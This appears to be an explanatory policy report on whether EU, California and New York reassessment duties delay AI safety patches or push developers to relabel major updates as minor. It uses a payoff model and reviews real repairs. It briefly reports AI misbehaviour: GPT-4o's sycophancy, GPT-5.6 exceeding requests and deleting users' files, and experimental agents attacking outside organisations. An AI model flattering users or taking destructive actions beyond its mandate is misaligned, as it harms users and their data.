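# Reassessment duties for updated AI models: do they delay safety patches or encourage developers to call major updates minor?

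## What reassessment duties require, and how often AI models change

A reassessment duty is an obligation, in a law or a code of practice, to test, document or report on an AI model again because it has changed. These duties exist because developers keep changing their models after release, so a safety assessment done at launch can soon be out of date. Few people want a full review of every small edit, so each duty has a modification threshold that a change must cross before the duty applies. EU product law calls a change that crosses it a "substantial modification", which is roughly one that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the product's compliance or alters its intended purpose. California and New York use similar wording in their AI laws but do much less to define it.

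Critics of these duties worry about two side effects. The first is patch deterrence, in which a developer delays, shrinks or drops a safety patch because it would trigger a reassessment duty. A safety patch is a change to a deployed model or its safeguards made mainly to reduce a known risk. The second is relabeling, in which a developer describes a change that crosses the threshold as one that does not. Splitting is a similar tactic, in which a developer divides a large change into several that each stay below the threshold.

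A developer might learn on Monday that a certain style of request gets its model to write working attack code. Its engineers could have a fix ready by Wednesday, but by then the developer also has to work out whether the fix triggers a legal process and whether that process must finish before the fix goes live. If it must, the public keeps using the flawed model until the process ends.

### Kinds of change to a deployed model

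The engineers can choose from several fixes. Some change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Others change only the system around the weights.

| Change | What the developer does | Does it alter the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Trains the model on new examples, for instance of refusing the harmful request | Yes |
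| System prompt | Rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of each user's message | No |
| Input and output filters | Adds or retunes separate software that blocks certain requests or answers | No, though a filter may be a small model with weights of its own |
| Tool access | Adds or removes the ability to search the web, run code or operate other software | No |
| Rollback | Withdraws a recent version and serves an earlier one | It puts older weights back into service, with no new training |

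Rollback is the most unusual entry, since the "new" version is one the developer has already released. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in 2025 after a seemingly routine update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a research summary from an AI governance nonprofit, cites press coverage of one exchange in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and ChatGPT congratulated them.

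CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) suggests that an update could legally count as a modification even if it leaves the model's weights unchanged, as a new filter does. The paper, which the Brussels think tank produced with input from members including Apple and Microsoft, proposes that regulators sort changes by layer: the model itself, the system around it (tools, data sources, system prompts), the safeguards (filters and safety thresholds), and the organisation (who oversees the system and who monitors it after release). CERRE argues that a change at any of the four layers can alter the risk, even if no code or training data changes. In its example, a personnel department lowers the cut-off score for shortlisting job candidates.

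### The EU AI Act: a new conformity assessment

The heaviest duty applies to what the EU AI Act calls high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. A system here is the finished product, which may include a general-purpose model like GPT or Claude. Before a high-risk system reaches the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data governance, human oversight and accuracy. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment if the system is substantially modified.

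According to CERRE, Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan, and as a result of which either the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements "is affected" or its intended purpose changes. The Act's explanatory text, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, sets a lower threshold. A change that "may affect" compliance is enough, and one of the examples is a change of operating system. Recitals guide the reading of EU law but are not binding, though a cautious legal department will still take the lower threshold into account.

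Neither wording contains an exception for changes that make a system safer. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on product rules, comes closer. According to CERRE, the guide's criteria include whether the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. Under the guide, a software update can count as maintenance if it does not affect compliance. Providers also do not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, so a "new assessment" need not start from nothing. It is unsettled how much of this applies to a safety patch for an AI system. In June 2026, when CERRE published, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

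The Wednesday fix could fall under this duty indirectly. If a recruitment tool runs on the flawed model, the company that sells the tool has to consider how the repaired model affects its own assessment. CERRE considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model in such a tool with a newer version. It finds that whether the change falls within the definition depends on how broad the vendor's first assessment was, because the definition excludes changes that a provider planned and assessed at the outset.

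The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law is formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Until the rules apply, nobody can observe the reassessment duty delaying a patch, so any claim that it will is a forecast.

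### The EU code of practice: the Model Report

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, and the Commission has published a code of practice that developers can sign as a way of complying with it. The code's safety chapter applies to models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

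Each signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report for every such model. The report explains why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable. As evidence, it must include the results of all relevant evaluations and how the developer ran them, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, a description of the safety mitigations and their limits, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The report is based on a four-step process: the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and, if they are not, adds mitigations and begins again.

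A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for acceptable risk "has been materially undermined". The code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) or its affordances (what it has access to). Such a change can come from further training, but also from additional tools or more computing power during use, neither of which alters the model's weights. Each time signatories update the report, they must also complete a full assessment, although they may reuse any earlier part that still holds. If they change the model deliberately, they must finish both the assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model.

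In the hypothetical example, if the flaw is bad enough, discovering it on Monday may already have undermined the case for acceptable risk. Under this trigger, the developer then owes an update whether or not it ships the patch on Wednesday. The code also lists serious incidents and near misses as grounds for an update.

A signatory must also send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code lifts this requirement if the model's capabilities, propensities and/or affordances "have not changed". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, words this exception more loosely. It lifts the requirement if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", and leaves out propensities and affordances. A shift toward flattery, like the one in GPT-4o, is a change in propensity.

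### California and New York: the transparency report

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By the time a developer deploys a new frontier model, or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report on its website. According to the text of the Act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the basic report needs only a contact mechanism, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that large developers already tend to publish at launch,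 satisfies the requirement if it contains these items. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

The Act does not define "substantially modified", though it defines a dozen other terms. Instead, it requires each large developer to describe in its published safety framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also provide the basic report, but they have no definition to consult and do not have to write one. The annual review of the Act's definitions is unlikely to fill this gap, because California's Department of Technology is required to review only three of them, and all three concern which models and companies the law covers.

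So the developer is supposed to write the test that it will later apply to itself. OpenAI's framework treats the EU Model Report and the Californian transparency report as a single document and lists when OpenAI will update that document for models subject to the EU Act. But it contains no separate test for "substantially modified" in the Californian sense. An outsider trying to tell whether an update to ChatGPT required a new report in California would have to guess that the European triggers apply there too.

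New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it close to California's law. Enforcement begins in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two laws' transparency report requirements as identical, including the trigger for new or substantially modified models and the requirement that large developers explain how they apply that trigger. New York's penalties for repeat violations are higher, at up to $3 million.

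The state laws require much less than the European rules. A developer must publish, on the day of release, a summary of whatever assessments its own framework called for, but the laws do not require new tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 and so has reasons to speak well of it, but its description of the law as formalising "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow" fits the text. Under the EU code, and later under the high-risk rules, a developer has to finish the assessment before releasing the changed product, which takes engineers, computing time and sometimes an outside evaluator. No one has published a price comparison of these tasks, so ranking the EU duties as more burdensome is an inference from what each duty requires, though a fairly safe one. For the Wednesday fix, the worst case is some hurried writing in California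 and a delayed release in the EU.

### How often models change

The burden of any of these duties depends on how often developers change their models and how many of those changes cross the threshold. The best available count is from The Future Society, which analysed 143 changelog entries from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. Over those sixteen months, the five companies together averaged about nine updates a month, or about one per company every two and a half weeks.

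The researchers sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk that the EU rules recognise. They found that 61.1% of updates could raise systemic risk, through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment, while 4.8% focused on improving safety or security. Out of 143 updates, that is about 87 and 7. Neither percentage matches a whole number of updates out of 143, so the true base was probably a little different, perhaps because some updates counted under more than one type. If a threshold had covered all the updates that could raise systemic risk, each developer would have owed a reassessment roughly once a month. The five companies together released a safety-focused update about once every ten weeks.

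"Could raise" is a judgement about types of update, and the researchers did not measure the risk of each one. The updates they single out for comprehensive assessment include longer outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's chatbot and the arrival of Google's Gemini app on iPhones, which gave more people access to the model without changing it. They did measure performance, and updated models scored on average 10.2% higher than their initial releases on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning. Such large changes between launches support the organisation's view that updates deserve more oversight than they get.

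The real number of safety patches was probably higher than seven, possibly by a wide margin. Changelogs record only what developers choose to announce, and a developer has good reason not to publicize a weakness it has just fixed. The count also ends in January 2025, before the EU published its code and California passed SB 53. The study therefore gives a rough baseline from before the three duties existed, and its low share of safety updates is not evidence that they deter patches.

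OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Within days a watchdog group accused the company of violating California's SB 53, and OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident in its compliance. By the middle of the year OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and *AISN #77*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported new models from SpaceXAI and Meta as well. Named releases like these are the easy cases under SB 53, because a transparency report is due whether the model counts as new or as a substantially modified version of an old one. The threshold for substantial modification matters for changes released under an existing name, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and a list of launches doesn't show how many of those there were.

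## The developer's choice: report the change, call it minor, or hold it back

A developer whose change crosses a modification threshold can report it, which here means meeting the reassessment duty before releasing the change. It can instead relabel the change as minor and release it at once, or hold it back and leave the deployed model as it is. A simple payoff model shows when a developer that considers only its own payoff would choose each option, and how patch deterrence and relabeling can both occur under the same rule.

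### What each option is worth

Releasing the change today is worth b to the developer. Reporting it costs C for testing, writing and legal work, and delays the release by d days, each of which costs the developer v. A developer that calls the change minor faces a penalty F with probability p. All payoffs are relative to holding the change back, which counts as 0.

| Option | Payoff to the developer |
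|---|---|
| Report | b − C − vd |
| Relabel | b − pF |
| Hold back | 0 |

Reporting and relabeling both bring in b, so the choice between them depends only on which costs less. The developer then releases the change if b is larger than that lower cost. Leaving ties aside:

- it reports when C + vd is smaller than both pF and b;
- it relabels when pF is smaller than both C + vd and b;
- it holds back when b is smaller than both C + vd and pF.

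A higher expected penalty can therefore lead a developer to report a change it would otherwise call minor, but only if the change is worth more (b) than it costs to report (C + vd). If it is worth less, the developer won't report it at any penalty, and tougher enforcement only leads the developer to hold the change back instead of calling it minor.

The relabeling payoff comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time and resources. He writes its expected utility as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms and U is the offender's utility function. For a risk-neutral offender, this reduces to Y − pf, or b − pF in the notation used here.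 Only the product of p and F matters to such an offender, so a 10% chance of a $50 million penalty deters as much as a 50% chance of a $10 million one. In Becker's analysis, people who dislike risk respond more to the size of the penalty, and people who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, in millions of dollars, and do not come from any real company. Reporting any change costs C = 1 and takes d = 20 days. The developer has two changes ready:

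- A safety patch would save it 0.02 a day for 40 days, so b = 0.8 and v = 0.02. Reporting it costs 1 + 0.4 = 1.4.
- A major upgrade would earn it 1 a day for 100 days, so b = 100 and v = 1. Reporting it costs 1 + 20 = 21.

| Expected penalty (pF) | Patch: report | Patch: relabel | Upgrade: report | Upgrade: relabel | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.6 | 0.75 | 79 | 99.95 | Relabels both |
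| 5 | −0.6 | −4.2 | 79 | 95 | Holds back the patch, relabels the upgrade |
| 25 | −0.6 | −24.2 | 79 | 75 | Holds back the patch, reports the upgrade |

When pF is between 0.8 and 21, the developer holds back the patch and calls the upgrade minor. Relabeling the patch would cost more than the patch is worth, while relabeling the upgrade is cheaper than reporting it. Raising pF above 21 stops the relabeling, but no increase in the penalty will get the patch released.

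When enforcement is very weak, the patch reaches users on time, but nobody has reassessed it. So if patches rarely arrive late today, that may be because developers don't expect anyone to enforce the duty, rather than because it is easy to meet.

Most of the cost of reporting the patch is the fixed cost C, while almost all of the cost of reporting the upgrade comes from delay. If the regulator let developers release first and report afterwards, reporting either change would cost 1. The developer would then report the upgrade once pF passed 1, instead of 21, but it would still hold back the patch, because it would gain only 0.8 by releasing it.

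A fast route for safety patches that cost 0.1 and caused no delay would solve that problem. The patch would then be worth 0.7, so the developer would use the fast route whenever pF exceeded 0.1, as long as it couldn't also pass off the upgrade as a patch.

### What the patch is worth to everyone else

The developer holds back the patch because it gains only 0.8 from releasing it. Other people may gain much more. If an attacker uses a flawed model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, and they may never have been the developer's customers. Economists call a harm like this an external cost, and Becker treats crime as one source of such costs. A patch can also have drawbacks for the developer, since a model that refuses more requests may annoy paying users, and announcing a fix reveals that there was a weakness.

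Suppose the flaw causes outsiders an expected loss of 0.25 a day for the same 40 days, or 10 in total. Reporting the patch and releasing it after 20 days would prevent half of that loss but leave the developer 0.6 worse off. The developer therefore holds the patch back, and outsiders bear the full expected loss of 10 instead of 5.

Liability can close some of this gap. If the developer expects to pay a share s of the outsiders' losses, it values the patch at 0.8 + 10s. The cost of reporting also rises, to 1.4 + 5s, because each day of delay now costs the developer more. With pF at 5, the developer reports and releases the patch once s passes 12%. Above 72%, reporting costs more than pF, so the developer breaks the rule and calls the patch minor to release it quickly.

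California is testing how far this kind of responsibility extends. In November 2026, it sued OpenAI over an attack by the company's experimental AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws and argues that people and businesses should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. The alleged failures happened during testing, so the case is not about a missing patch to a released model. But if the state wins, developers will have more reason to treat outsiders' losses as their own.

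Reputation can also add to b, since users may leave a developer if they learn it left a dangerous flaw unfixed. This effect is weakest for flaws that only the developer knows about.

### The penalties in California and the EU

The law limits F, which the worked example lets take any value. SB 53's penalty clause (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, on Public.Law) ties each penalty to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The clause covers only large frontier developers, so it sets no penalty for a smaller developer that skips the basic transparency report.

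A large developer that calls a major change minor would fail to publish a report the Act requires, and it might also violate the Act by breaching its own safety framework. If a court counted these as separate violations, F could exceed $1 million, but this is a reading of the clause that no court has ruled on.

Amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty for a single violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk, in the text on AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) page, includes harm of more than $1 billion, which is over a thousand times that maximum.

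If F is 1 and reporting costs 21, the developer in the example would not report an upgrade even if detection were certain. But California's duty should cost far less, since it requires no new tests. If the report took $100,000 of work and caused no delay, and the penalty were the maximum for one violation, reporting would be cheaper than relabeling once p passed 10%.

The cap also rules out very large fines, a standard way to make up for weak detection. Becker points out that catching offenders costs public money while raising a fine costs very little, so if offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy is a low chance of conviction with a very large fine. Under a $1 million cap, a 2% chance of conviction gives an expected penalty of at most $20,000 per violation.

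The EU can fine developers much more. The European Commission's *Article 101* page, which carries the text in force since July 2026, gives the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine providers for intentional or negligent breaches of the AI Act, and for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A developer that repeated a false label in such a reply could therefore be committing a further offence.

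A company with a turnover of €10 billion would face a maximum fine of €300 million. If a euro is worth about a dollar, both failures in the worked example would occur together for this company when p is between roughly 0.3% and 7%. If it put its chance of a maximum fine at 3%, it would hold back the patch and call the upgrade minor.

Few companies should expect the maximum fine, however. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep fines proportionate, so an unreported safety patch would probably draw a much smaller fine than an unreported upgrade.

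A developer that is caught also risks more than a fine. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can keep a model off the market as an interim measure before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, so it could hardly do this over a missing document alone. If it did act, a 60-day ban on the upgrade in the example would cost the developer 60. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes the separate fines and periodic penalties that the Digital Omnibus added for AI systems built on their provider's own model.

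There is far less evidence for p. The AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool may matter most for relabeling, because the engineers who built a change know how large it is. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. The investigation gives some indication of how the EU responds to public incidents, but little of how likely it is to notice a mislabeled update.

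The chance that a developer is caught calling a major update minor grows over time. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, and its own investigative steps restart that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. A 2% chance of discovery each year adds up to almost 10% over five years.

### Batching, splitting and moving the fix

Real developers have more than three options. The responses described below are predictions based on the payoffs, not on observed cases in AI.

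A developer could respond by batching several fixes into one report, so that it incurs C only once. Three patches like the one in the example are together worth 2.4, more than the 2.2 needed to report them, so the developer would release all three even though it would hold back any one of them alone. But if the three become ready a week apart, they lose 0.42 of their value while waiting, and the batch is no longer worth reporting. A developer could also attach a patch to an upgrade that it already plans to report. The patch then adds nothing to C, and it is worth including if the upgrade's reporting process starts within 20 days. In either case, users wait longer than necessary for the first fix.

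Splitting suits large changes better. Suppose the developer divides the upgrade into ten equal parts and releases one every two days. The average part is released nine days late, for a total loss of 9. Reporting the whole upgrade results in a loss of 21, so splitting leaves the developer with a smaller loss if the rule applies to each part separately. This holds even at the expected penalty of 25 that would otherwise lead the developer to report. Applying the rule to the combined size of successive changes would remove this advantage.

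A developer can also address a flaw by adding a filter instead of retraining the model. If only retraining triggers the duty, a filter that gives the developer three-quarters of the patch's value is worth 0.6, while the retrained model is worth −0.6 after reporting. The filter gives users some protection immediately, but the flaw stays in the weights, where an attacker may reach it with a request that the filter doesn't recognise. Filters are often the sensible choice anyway because engineers can add and remove them quickly, so using one is weak evidence that a developer is avoiding the duty. The incentive to avoid the duty this way disappears if the threshold covers changes to safeguards as well as weights, as CERRE proposes.

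Finally, a developer can trim a change until it falls just below the threshold. Economists have studied the same behaviour in tax systems with "notches", cutoffs at which a person's total tax bill jumps. Someone who earns slightly more than the cutoff can end up with less money after tax. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, used administrative records to examine notches in Pakistan's income tax. The final version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, describes the expected pattern as an excess of people just below the cutoff and a shortage just above it.

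A reassessment duty also creates a notch, a jump in cost at the threshold. If reporting a change slightly over the threshold costs 21, the developer does better to trim the change to below the threshold unless the trimmed part is worth more than 21. In a safety patch, the trimmed part may be some of the protection.

The Pakistani data are also a reason to doubt that every developer will do this. Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp bunching, but most taxpayers who would have been better off earning less did not respond. AI developers may respond more than ordinary taxpayers because they have lawyers and engineers who follow these rules closely. But a compliance team that routinely reports changes may never work out whether the developer would gain by doing otherwise.

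Researchers can't yet run the same test on AI updates. They can count the taxpayers on each side of an income cutoff, but "substantially modified" has no agreed scale. Even if it had one, a cluster of changes just below the threshold wouldn't show whether developers had made the changes smaller or only described them that way.

### What the payoff model leaves out

The payoff model's largest omission is that a developer may honestly not know whether a change crosses the reporting threshold, because the thresholds in California and the EU are both vague. If q is the developer's estimate of the probability that a regulator would decide that the change crosses it, the expected penalty for calling the change minor is qpF instead of pF.

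Under strict enforcement, with pF at 25, the developer reports the upgrade if the line is clear. If the line is unclear, it reports the upgrade only when q is above 84% (21/25), and it holds back the patch when q is above 3.2% (0.8/25). A vague threshold can therefore bring back both relabeling and withheld patches, even when the penalty is high enough to prevent relabeling under a clear line.

The law sometimes distinguishes honest mistakes from lies, which that calculation does not. SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but this doesn't excuse a failure to publish a required report. Article 101 requires intent or negligence. Such protections reduce the expected penalty for a developer that can plausibly argue its change was minor, which makes the developer more likely to release the change without a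 report. A risk-averse legal department would instead push toward reporting the change or holding it back.

In the model, both changes also have the same chance of detection, although outsiders can notice a major upgrade far more easily than a small patch. The model includes the burden of reassessment but not its benefits. Testing may reveal that a patch doesn't work or causes a new problem, which the developer would usually want to know before release. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example, seemed routine until people used it and found it sycophantic.

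Under the EU code, a serious enough flaw can itself trigger a Model Report update, so holding a patch back may not spare the developer the report. In the example, the developer then incurs C = 1 even if it never releases the patch, so holding back is worth −1, while reporting and releasing the patch is still worth −0.6. With pF at 5, hiding the flaw is worth −5 and quietly releasing the patch is worth −4.2. The developer therefore files the report and releases the patch, although users still wait 20 days for it.

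## Whether reassessment duties delay safety fixes to AI models

Of the reassessment duties that already apply, only the EU code of practice can require a developer to finish new tests before releasing a changed model. If a legal duty is delaying safety patches today, it is most likely the one in Measure 7.6 of the code.

### Measure 7.6 step by step

Measure 7.6, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the rest of the chapter, is the rule that a developer must update its Model Report once it has reason to think that its justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The developer must list in advance the foreseeable conditions that would overturn the justification, and these come first among the measure's five examples of grounds for an update:

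- one of the conditions on the developer's own list has come about;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or soon will;
- people now use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one;
- new findings or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

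The deadline for updating the report depends on what prompted the update. A developer that learns something new about an unchanged model has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. Only a deliberate change to the model has to wait until the assessment and report are finished. Once the developer has approved the updated report internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to it.

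Measure 7.7 lets a developer deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification, the conditions that would overturn it and an account of how the developer decided to proceed. The detailed test results, the description of mitigations and any outside evaluators' reports can follow. The extra days give developers more time to write but hardly any more time to test, since they can't credibly justify the risks of a changed model they haven't tested.

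In the worked example, finding the flaw on Monday may trigger the report update before Wednesday's patch exists. The developer could then argue that it may release the patch at once and finish the report within a reasonable time, without the 20-day wait assumed there. This argument is weaker if the patch materially changes the model, because the patch may then count as a separate trigger with the stricter deadline. The code doesn't specify how the two deadlines combine.

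### A filter, a retrained model and a rollback

Suppose the developer's first fix is a new output filter that blocks attack code. The code's glossary treats versions with different safety mitigations as versions of the same model, and the code lists filtering as an example of such a mitigation. The assessment should already have covered the model without the filter, because the code gives evaluation teams access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Adding the filter doesn't invalidate those results, and it gives the developer one more reason to call the risk acceptable. The developer would have to update its internal description of its safeguards, but it probably wouldn't have to do another assessment before release. That could change if the new filter replaced an older one that had caught something else.

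Retraining the model to refuse the same requests is harder to classify. The code also lists this as a safety mitigation, but Measure 7.6 includes further post-training and changes in a model's propensities among its grounds for reassessment, and retraining involves both. Of the three fixes, this one is most likely to wait for a full assessment.

A rollback should usually not require reassessment, because the developer has already assessed the earlier version and described it in a Model Report. Withdrawing a model is also one of the steps the code prescribes when a developer finds the risks unacceptable. But a rollback would reopen any other security hole that the withdrawn update had closed, and newer test methods may have since shown that the earlier assessment was too optimistic.

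A regulator or court could disagree with these readings of the text. If the readings are right, the duty mainly affects fixes that change the model's weights.

### Can a safer model undermine its own justification?

On one reading, a patch that lowers risk can never trigger Measure 7.6, because the developer has already justified a higher level of risk. The five grounds would then be only examples of reasons to think the justification has failed, and a changed propensity would count only if it gave such a reason. The code's recitals support this reading. Under them, signatories are to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and to keep scrutiny proportionate to that risk. Delaying refusal training for a month, when the same code recommends it, would serve neither principle.

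Measure 7.6 can also be read as covering safety patches. It refers to propensities that "have changed or will change materially", doesn't limit this to changes for the worse, and contains no exemption for patches. The code exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from the six-monthly update, but not from the update triggered by material changes.

There is also a practical argument for the stricter reading, which is that before testing, a developer knows only that it intended to lower the risk. The code itself mentions that such a fix can backfire, since training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances of that behaviour harder to spot. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. If an update makes the first system more accurate for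 elderly patients, the second may perform worse, even though nobody has changed it, because the risk scores no longer mean what they did when its vendor tested it.

The code's "lighter-touch" evaluations could settle many of these cases without a full assessment. Signatories must run these evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they choose in advance, and widen the assessment if the results call for it. A developer could test the retrained model, confirm that it refuses attack code and otherwise behaves as before, and conclude that the change has not undermined its justification. That seems the most sensible reading of the code for a narrow patch, while a broad retraining run would still need the full process. But the developer makes this judgement at its own risk, and a cautious legal department may prefer to wait.

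### How quickly developers have repaired models

The best-documented repair is OpenAI's April 2025 fix to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the faulty update combined several candidate improvements, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that steers training toward some answers and away from others. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

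OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. The first fix arrived about two days after the rollout finished, and the rollback was complete after about four. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

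OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

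The EU published its code in July 2025, so this episode isn't evidence of how a developer behaves under Measure 7.6. If the measure had applied, it probably wouldn't have covered the rollback or the prompt change, although the code requires the Model Report to include the system prompt. The harmful update fits the measure much better because it involved new post-training and materially changed the model's propensities. In this case, the duty would have slowed the harmful update more than the repair.

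A full assessment might have missed the problem anyway. The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It mentions public mental health only as an example of other risks a developer should consider. A developer whose ordinary review had no test for flattery might not have written one for the AI Office.

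GPT-5.6 needed a different kind of fix in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, reported that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users had asked for, though they still did so rarely. On 12 July, an entry in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), recorded that several developers had lost files and entire databases. According to Techzine, one of them lost nearly everything on his Mac.

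Four days later, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained the cause in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. The deletions happened most often when users gave Codex, the company's coding assistant, full access to their computers with its protections switched off. The model would try to change the user's home folder setting to a temporary folder, make a mistake, and delete the real home folder. Sottiaux announced three measures, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes: a change to the developer message (standing instructions similar to a system prompt), an effort to move users to safer permission settings, and more safeguards in the software around the model. By 20 August, OpenAI had also changed Codex to check what a command is about to delete, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files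 Without Consent* (2026), which cites The Decoder.

All of these measures work without changing the model's weights. OpenAI had engineering reasons to choose them, apart from the law. According to its system card, OpenAI puts GPT-5.6's rules for when to ask users for confirmation in the system message, partly so that it can update them quickly if a problem appears. A developer that builds its products this way can release a first fix quickly and retrain the model later, regardless of what Measure 7.6 requires for the retraining.

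A quick fix can also fall short, as happened with the chatbot Grok. In January 2026 its developer, xAI, faced widespread criticism because people were using Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the company first limited image generation and editing, then announced a wider block on 14 January. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports that Grok was still editing such images. A short test before release might have revealed the gap, but it would have left the earlier, weaker limits in place for longer.

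### What a full assessment takes

The code's one figure for the length of an assessment is at least 20 business days, which it describes as appropriate for most risks and methods. This covers designing or adapting tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. Evaluation teams can work on several risks in parallel, so the time needed doesn't multiply with the number of tests.

Using outside evaluators can add to the delay. The code generally requires them for a full assessment, but it excuses a developer that searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. A developer with no evaluator lined up would need eight weeks to run the call and then the evaluation, though one with a standing arrangement would avoid most of that.

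| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o: end of rollout to prompt change | 2 days |
| GPT-4o: end of rollout to completed rollback | About 4 days |
| Grok: first limits to wider block | About 1 week |
| GPT-5.6: OECD entry to announced measures | 4 days |
| GPT-5.6: OECD entry to report of the deletion check | 39 days |
| EU code: time for a typical evaluation | At least 28 days |
| EU code: typical evaluation after a public call for evaluators | At least 56 days |

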